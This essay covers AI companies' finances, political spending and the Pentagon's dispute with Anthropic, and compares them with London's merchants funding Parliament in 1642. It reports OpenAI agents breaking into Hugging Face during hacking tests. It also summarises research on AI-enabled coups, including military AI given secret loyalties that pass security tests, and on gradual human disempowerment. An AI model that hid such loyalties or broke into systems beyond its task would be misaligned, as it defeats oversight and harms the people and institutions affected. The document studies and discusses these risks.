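Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in the autumn of 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company took in $17 billion in the three months to 30 September, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier.

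It still made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company mainly blamed computing power that it had bought at short notice and at high prices. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge, recorded because the company's convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares) had risen in value.

Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's annual revenue is $68 billion, slightly less than the next year's bill and about a thirteenth of the whole commitment. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit,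 enough to pay the first year's bill twice. To pay the rest, it needs its sales to keep growing or investors to keep supplying money. It therefore has good reason to avoid a political quarrel that might frighten its customers or delay its data centres.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is similar in size by valuation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the value of each company at close to $1 trillion and describes Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI models run on, as the most valuable company in the world. These valuations are what investors think the companies are worth, not money the companies can spend.

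### Two sides in the midterms

The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, says the AI industry's heavy political spending began in late 2024, when AI companies joined other businesses in giving millions of dollars to Donald Trump's inauguration. It argues that the gifts bought influence over policy. That is hard to prove from the timing, because Trump might have favoured light regulation anyway.

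For the congressional elections of November 2026, the money went mainly to super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they act independently of candidates. The two main networks were Leading the Future, which wanted light regulation and a single national law overriding the states' own AI laws, and Public First, which wanted stronger safeguards. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave it another $25 million. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Anthropic and the president of its closest rival were therefore funding opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation.

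Both networks courted both parties. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that Leading the Future's Democratic arm had praised a candidate in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement. Another AI-funded advertisement recommended a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". According to Citation Needed, a project that tracks political money, Leading the Future's three committees had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats and $8 million opposing Democrats by the summer. These donors spent as if they cared more about AI policy than about which party won.

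Most of that last sum must have been spent on Alex Bores, a member of New York's state legislature who had co-written the state's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's side defeated Bores despite being outspent, but it did not get a friendlier candidate.

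Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's analysis of official filings, which puts spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million. That is still more than two-fifths of the $50.7 million the two networks spent in all the primaries. Bores told The Intercept that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Leading the Future did badly in the general election. Its most expensive competitive race was for the Senate in South Carolina, where two of its groups spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." By Gage's count, the network entered two other competitive races and lost both.

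Public First did better, but Gage found that while the Democrats it backed won, most of the Republicans it backed lost. Since Republicans did badly whichever network backed them, the swing to the Democrats explains these results better than the AI money does. Gage makes a similar point about a third set of groups, which tried to make AI money a liability for anyone who took it. All ten candidates they opposed in the general election lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than forty House seats.

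### How much they spent

According to Gage, the AI groups had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. The industry's side spent $27.9 million of this, and the groups that wanted stricter rules or attacked AI money spent $44.4 million. These figures come from a tracker that collects official filings every six hours, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. Stan cites a total of $79 million across 68 seats, from a different tracker.

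Neither total is complete. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and its affiliates announced in April that they had raised more than $140 million. One affiliate is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. The Intercept found that the network had moved more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware. A watchdog alleges that this broke the disclosure rules, and the network did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

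The $79 million that the AI groups spent is small by the standards of American elections. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) counts about $4 billion of spending by outside groups in the year's congressional races, so the AI groups' share was about 2 per cent. MAGA Inc.'s *FEC Form 3X* (2026), a filing by a super PAC that supports Trump, records payments of $471.2 million in 2026 up to 23 November, about six times what all the AI groups spent.

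It is also small compared with the companies' revenue. In the third quarter Anthropic took in about $185 million a day, so its $40 million gift was about five hours' revenue. Three weeks' revenue would have matched what all outside groups spent on the congressional races. Companies need revenue to cover their expenses, and one that makes an operating loss would have to find the money for political spending elsewhere. Even so, the AI companies could have spent far more on these elections than they did, and the results are weak evidence of what greater spending would do.

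Some of the donors had lost enthusiasm before election day. Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, which he called "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent and says it will return in 2028.

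It is less clear how much voters cared. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought AI had not decided votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. But Gage cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both could be right, because someone may care a lot about AI and vote for the party they would have chosen anyway.

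Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States. Companies that have promised hundreds of billions of dollars for infrastructure need somewhere to build it, which gives small towns some power over them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

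In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department, but the two later disagreed over its terms. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

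Talks failed, and in February 2026 Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The department labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The label lets the department remove Claude from its own systems and stop defence contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down.

The department had relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In late August a federal judge in California struck down one designation. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

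Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered necessary and authorised. Anthropic disagreed and was considering a further appeal (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In the meantime, the Pentagon can continue removing Claude.

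Katsas's reasoning depends on a power that ordinary suppliers lack. A company that sells rifles can't change how they work after the army has them, but an AI company can release a new version of its model that refuses certain tasks. The court accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear this, though it did not find that Anthropic had done it.

The government also used its power against Anthropic, which lost the contract and was officially labelled a danger to the country. But the contract was worth little more than one day of the company's third-quarter revenue, so Anthropic could easily afford to lose it. Its quarterly revenue grew from under $5 billion to $17 billion during the first nine months of 2026, and the dispute was going on for most of that time. The label may have cost Anthropic some business with defence contractors, but it clearly did not cripple the company.

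Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. It gave up a contract it could have kept by accepting the department's terms, which suggests it meant what it said about surveillance and weapons. But a reputation for holding to its principles may be worth more than $200 million to a company that must recruit scarce researchers and win over cautious customers. It is impossible to tell from the dispute how much each motive mattered, because either would have led Anthropic to refuse.

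### Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the same month the dispute became public. American forces chose targets with the help of Maven, a military system made by the software company Palantir. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time.

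If that is right, the Pentagon was fighting a war with the help of a company it had just called a security risk. It had decided to stop using Claude but evidently could not do so at once. A government that is free to replace a supplier may still depend on it for months, possibly at a critical time.

One of the strikes killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one. A supplier that knows so little about how a customer uses its product would struggle to bargain over any particular use, even if the customer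 can't do without the product.

### Auditors, a lawsuit and Congress

Four days after the appeals court ruled against it, Anthropic signed an agreement with the same administration. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary safety commitments, and Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it too. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Trump then set up a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

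The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the companies on 3 December. Under the terms agreed there, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. It is to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, one purpose of the controls is to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways".

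The companies gave up little. The commitments are still voluntary, each company hires its own auditor, and the auditors have no deadline. By the end of January each company will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it has kept to the accord. Even if the auditors are strict, nothing in the agreement requires a company to act on what they find.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an incident that July. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times, in *California sues OpenAI* (2026), reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Unlike a voluntary accord, which OpenAI can leave when it likes,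 the lawsuit requires a response.

Congress may go further. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Hashim expects them to pass a law within months that requires companies to test their most powerful models and get approval for them. Trump would have to sign it. Hashim made this forecast the morning after the Democrats' large election victory, and it may be too confident.

Hashim also expects the companies to soften their opposition to regulation, because they don't want to anger the new Congress and because a Democrat may win the presidency in 2028. Some of them donated to Trump's inauguration just after his party won, so it would not be surprising if they now tried to get on with the party that beat it.

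## Whether the comparison between London's merchants and AI companies holds

No scholar seems to have applied *Behemoth* to AI companies. The closest is *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a set of essays on technology billionaires. It quotes the line from *Leviathan* about corporations as worms in the entrails of the state, and treats it as a warning that colonial companies would capture governments. But Hobbes complained about corporations of every kind, including chartered towns. In *The Mortal God*, the blogger cadoyle finds Hobbes's Leviathan in a Texas data centre, which would make the technology industry the sovereign instead of a source of money for the sovereign's enemies.

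### Five conditions

Hobbes never set out a general theory of when private wealth leads to civil war. The following conditions are an inference from his account of 1642:

1. Two rival bodies claim the right to rule.
2. The government lacks money or other means of its own.
3. Private bodies hold what it lacks.
4. Whoever supplies those means can get an army.
5. The private bodies expect to gain from a change of government.

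By Hobbes's account, London met all five conditions. But most of its great overseas merchants seem to have backed the King, so the last condition is doubtful even for London.

No rival government claims to rule the United States. Americans still settle who governs through elections and courts, and the AI companies' recent disputes were about contracts and regulation. A narrower quarrel over authority arose in early 2025, when Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, led a new Department of Government Efficiency. According to court documents that Atal and colleagues cite, people working with the department could alter the Treasury code that controls payments such as social security and tax refunds. Atal and colleagues think the administration probably hoped to freeze spending that Congress had approved. Charles and his Parliament also fought over public money, but by summer 1642 each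 was raising an army.

The US government is also far richer than Charles was. The £100,000 that Londoners raised for Essex in September 1642 was this share of the Crown's yearly revenue in the later 1630s:

£100,000 ÷ £1,000,000 = 10 per cent.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year. The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, so the equivalent share is:

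$68 billion ÷ $5,200 billion = 1.3 per cent.

Even this overstates Anthropic's strength. Parliament could spend the City's loan at once, but Anthropic needs its revenue to cover its expenses, which were higher than its revenue in that quarter. A loan as large as the City's, relative to government revenue, would be $520 billion, about three and a half times the cash, short-term investments and credit that Anthropic has available. The government also has little need of such a lender. With a deficit of about $1.8 trillion, as in 2025, it borrows $68 billion every two weeks.

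The proportions could change quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 per cent in one quarter. At that rate, which is unlikely to last, it would reach a tenth of federal revenue in about sixteen months.

The government depends on private companies much more for computing than for money. The national-security site Lawfare reports that a Pentagon programme for commanding its forces and a cloud-computing programme for the intelligence agencies both rely on companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. Amazon's cloud business said in 2020 that it served more than 6,000 government agencies, including the CIA. Such companies are difficult to replace quickly, as the Pentagon found when it tried to stop using Claude.

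AI companies have other resources that a government might need. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic names AI companies themselves as a source of risk. He points out that they control large data centres, know best how to use the most advanced models, and in some cases could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users every day. Fortune (2026) reports that he is uneasy about how much power has become concentrated in the industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident". But several companies have these resources, whereas Essex could probably turn only to Londoners in the autumn of 1642.

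An AI company would not be able to buy an army. Hobbes thought most common people would fight for whoever paid them, but American soldiers get their wages from the Treasury and swear an oath to the Constitution, and a company that offered them more would probably end up in court. Control of military technology might give a company some power over the use of force, but Hobbes described power that came from paying soldiers.

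AI companies also seem to have little to gain from a change of regime. They need paying customers, courts that enforce contracts and, in Anthropic's case, investors willing to help fund some $895 billion of promised spending. Civil disorder would threaten all of these. They have found it easier to seek favours from the existing government than to replace it. Atal and colleagues report that technology billionaires gave nearly $400 million to Donald Trump's 2024 campaign, and that companies such as OpenAI and Palantir seek defence contracts. This resembles the position of the Levant merchants, who depended on the Crown. A company shut out by the government might have more in common with the colonial merchants, but Anthropic sued when the Pentagon blacklisted it, and then signed a safety agreement with the same administration.

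### How AI could replace the people rulers need

At present, the comparison holds best for the government's dependence on private technology. Three works published in 2025 explain how more capable AI could make this dependence dangerous, and none of these explanations requires companies to lend money.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a very small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. A coup normally needs soldiers and officials who will take part, and others who will stand aside. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways to do without them:

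- Political or military leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them.
- The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, so that military systems pass their security tests and later act for that person.
- A few insiders could keep to themselves AI that far surpasses everyone else's at hacking, planning and designing weapons.

The first of these depends on replacing people, and the other two depend on controlling the technology. Money matters mainly because such systems are expensive to build.

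The City paid for an army and then lost control of it. If military AI were secretly loyal to a company, the company would control a force that somebody else had paid for. But anyone plotting to use that force would have to trust the AI, with few loyal people left to keep it in check. If the systems turned out to have aims of their own, the plotter could be in the same position as the City in 1647, when the New Model Army marched in.

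*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower change that requires no plot. It argues that governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because governments cannot function without them. People pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army and police, and they can refuse orders. As AI takes over this work, a government has less reason to keep its people educated, prosperous or content, even if it continues to hold elections. Each step may look sensible on its own, because automation saves money and a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals.

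Companies speed this up by turning economic power into political power. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying, and favourable laws then bring in more profit. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that an obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, could backfire because citizens who used to support the state would come to depend on it. They share Hobbes's view that people pursuing private gain can do great public harm without any common plan. But Hobbes feared people who would not support their government, while Kulveit and colleagues expect the harm to come from a government that no longer needs its people.

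Drago and Laine (2025) base their argument in *The Intelligence Curse* on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that lives on oil revenue gains little by educating its people, because it does not need their taxes. Drago and Laine expect AI companies to become "the new rentiers", collecting payments from businesses throughout the economy that use AI instead of staff. Governments would then live largely on taxes from AI companies and other big businesses.

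Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. They would take it as a sign that the curse had begun if the accounts of rich democracies started to look like those of Saudi Arabia, where oil provides about 75 per cent of government revenue. In 2022 corporate taxes of all kinds provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Money plays a larger part in their argument than in the other two works, but only after AI has replaced most workers, because until then a government has plenty of other people to tax.

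Charles's rule without a Parliament is a closer parallel to this argument than the City's loans to Parliament. He called a Parliament only when he had to pay for a war against the Scots. A king with a few rich companies to tax and machines to fight for him might never have called one. AI companies would then resemble the customs farmers, who helped Charles rule alone, rather than the City, which paid for his opponents' army.

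### Doubts about the three arguments

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption matters for AI companies, which need paying customers, working courts and reliable electricity. If AI damaged the economy and the state badly enough, it could also damage the companies that make it. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that the economy might keep serving other businesses and AI systems after most people had lost their influence, so the companies need not suffer.

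The evidence for the resource curse is mixed. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person and had each lived under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. Norway, already a stable democracy when it found oil, used the money to benefit nearly everyone. The source of a government's income evidently does not determine how it treats people. Drago and Laine accept this, but they think autocrats mostly share their wealth when they fear a revolt, and that AI surveillance and weapons could remove that fear.

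Another difficulty is that AI able to run the whole economy might be beyond anyone's control, and then it would hardly matter which company collected the payments. Drago and Laine expect slower progress, with several rival powers and no single winner. They are also unsure whether AI would make coups easier. Fewer people would have to agree before an army of machines acted, but its owners could write strict permissions into the software. Which effect is stronger would depend on who wrote the permissions and who could check them.

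### What AI companies lack

An AI company has nothing like London's trained bands or its twelve-mile line of defences. Atal and colleagues contrast today's technology billionaires with the old colonial companies, which kept their own armies. When the billionaires want territory, they have to ask a state for help.

*Anthropic and Alignment*, from the newsletter Stratechery, makes a blunter argument based on Amodei's comparison of selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, the article argues, a company that insists on deciding how the armed forces may use it is building a rival to them. The government would then have to make the company submit or destroy it, because "the ones with guns aren't going to tolerate it".

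The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how a government might shut down an AI company. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The company rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all have military contracts, so the order could have ruined Anthropic if taken literally. Stratechery notes that the law seems to limit the ban to work done under government contracts. According to Amodei, the department also threatened to make Anthropic remove its safeguards by using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president wide powers over private industry. Charles could seize merchants' bullion at the Tower, but he had no comparable way to shut down the City's business.

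Stratechery's argument shows that an AI company is unlikely to defy a united government, but it applies much less to a divided one. In 1642 both sides had men with guns, and some Londoners may have paid for Parliament's army because they feared the King's. If two American leaders each claimed to command the armed forces, a company threatened by one could turn to the other for protection.

Other critics object to the companies' claim to authority. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* argues that the nation-state must have a monopoly on the use of force. The magazine Compact questions Amodei's view that, because Congress moves slowly, a company that understands the technology can protect the public in the meantime. Hobbes would have agreed with both, since he listed private judgement of good and evil among the doctrines that destroy a state. But both arguments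 are about who ought to decide, so they are not evidence of who would be able to in a crisis.

Competition also weakens the companies. On the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to supply models for classified work. London's lenders were rivals too, but the City could set quotas for loans and tax its citizens. AI companies have no common body with such powers, so they would struggle to organize a joint refusal to supply a government. But competition would not stop two claimants to power from each finding a supplier.

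The City could do these things because it was a government. A few technologists want something similar. In 2021 the governor of Nevada proposed letting technology companies set up local governments, with their own taxes, school districts and courts, if they bought at least 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion. He soon dropped the idea. Facebook pays part of the cost of policing Menlo Park, California, where it has its headquarters. Neither example comes close to the City's command of 8,000 militiamen.

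How the City governed itself also mattered. Atal and colleagues cite David Ciepley's observation that absolute monarchs used to charter towns and guilds that elected their own leaders, whereas democracies now mostly charter companies whose members have no vote. London's politics changed in December 1641 because its citizens elected a new Common Council. An AI company's users cannot vote out its chief executive, and at some technology companies special shares keep the founder in control even if other shareholders object. Such a company could change sides much faster than the City did, because one person might be able to make the decision. Its employees could still resign or refuse to help, but they could not elect a different leader.

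Even a perfect match with 1642 would be weak evidence about the future. The five conditions come from one war, as a partisan described it many years later, so they were bound to fit that war. To test them, a historian would have to look for cases where all five held but no war followed, and for wars that broke out without them. Charles fought for nearly four years without the City's money, which is another reason not to rely on the conditions too heavily. Merchants who help to bring down a ruler also do not always leave their country worse off. Atal and colleagues mention the Dutch Republic, where cities and merchants took power from a monarchy and government became more democratic.

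### A model the army already uses

Someone who accepts all these objections could still reply that control of an AI model in military use may matter more than money. A lender has little influence once he has handed over the money, as the City discovered in 1647. Soldiers may use a model every day, so a company that can alter it or switch it off keeps some influence for as long as they rely on it.

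Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the best example so far. Atal and colleagues say that in 2022 Musk cut off Ukrainian forces' access in order to stop a planned counter-offensive against Russia. He did not need to lobby or persuade any Ukrainian official. A senior Pentagon official later recalled a series of meetings about how to respond, and said the department could not simply hold Musk in breach of contract. By this account, Musk affected what an army could do during a war without having an army of his own.

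AI companies may not be able to cut off service as directly as SpaceX can. SpaceX operates its own satellites, but the Pentagon used Claude through Amazon's top-secret cloud and Palantir's software, so other companies stood between Anthropic and the soldiers. Those companies may not side with Anthropic. According to a report that Stratechery quotes, an Anthropic official talked to a Palantir executive about the American raid that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The executive took this as a sign that Anthropic disapproved, and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had objected to the operation.

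Refusing to supply a model is also a weaker power than commanding an army. A company that withdraws its model might make an army slower or less accurate, but it cannot order the soldiers to change sides. The army can also look for another supplier, as the Pentagon did when it turned to OpenAI. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would make any one company's refusal less damaging. Using several providers would help less against secret loyalties, since one compromised system might do great harm before anyone replaced it.

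Control of a model would matter most in a short crisis, when two leaders were giving the armed forces conflicting orders and nobody had time to change suppliers. Human soldiers can decide whom to obey, but an AI system would act as its training and instructions led it to, and its makers might have settled that months earlier without expecting such a crisis. In 1642 King and Parliament fought over who appointed the officers of the militia. If AI systems did much of an army's work, the equivalent dispute would be over who could change the systems' instructions.
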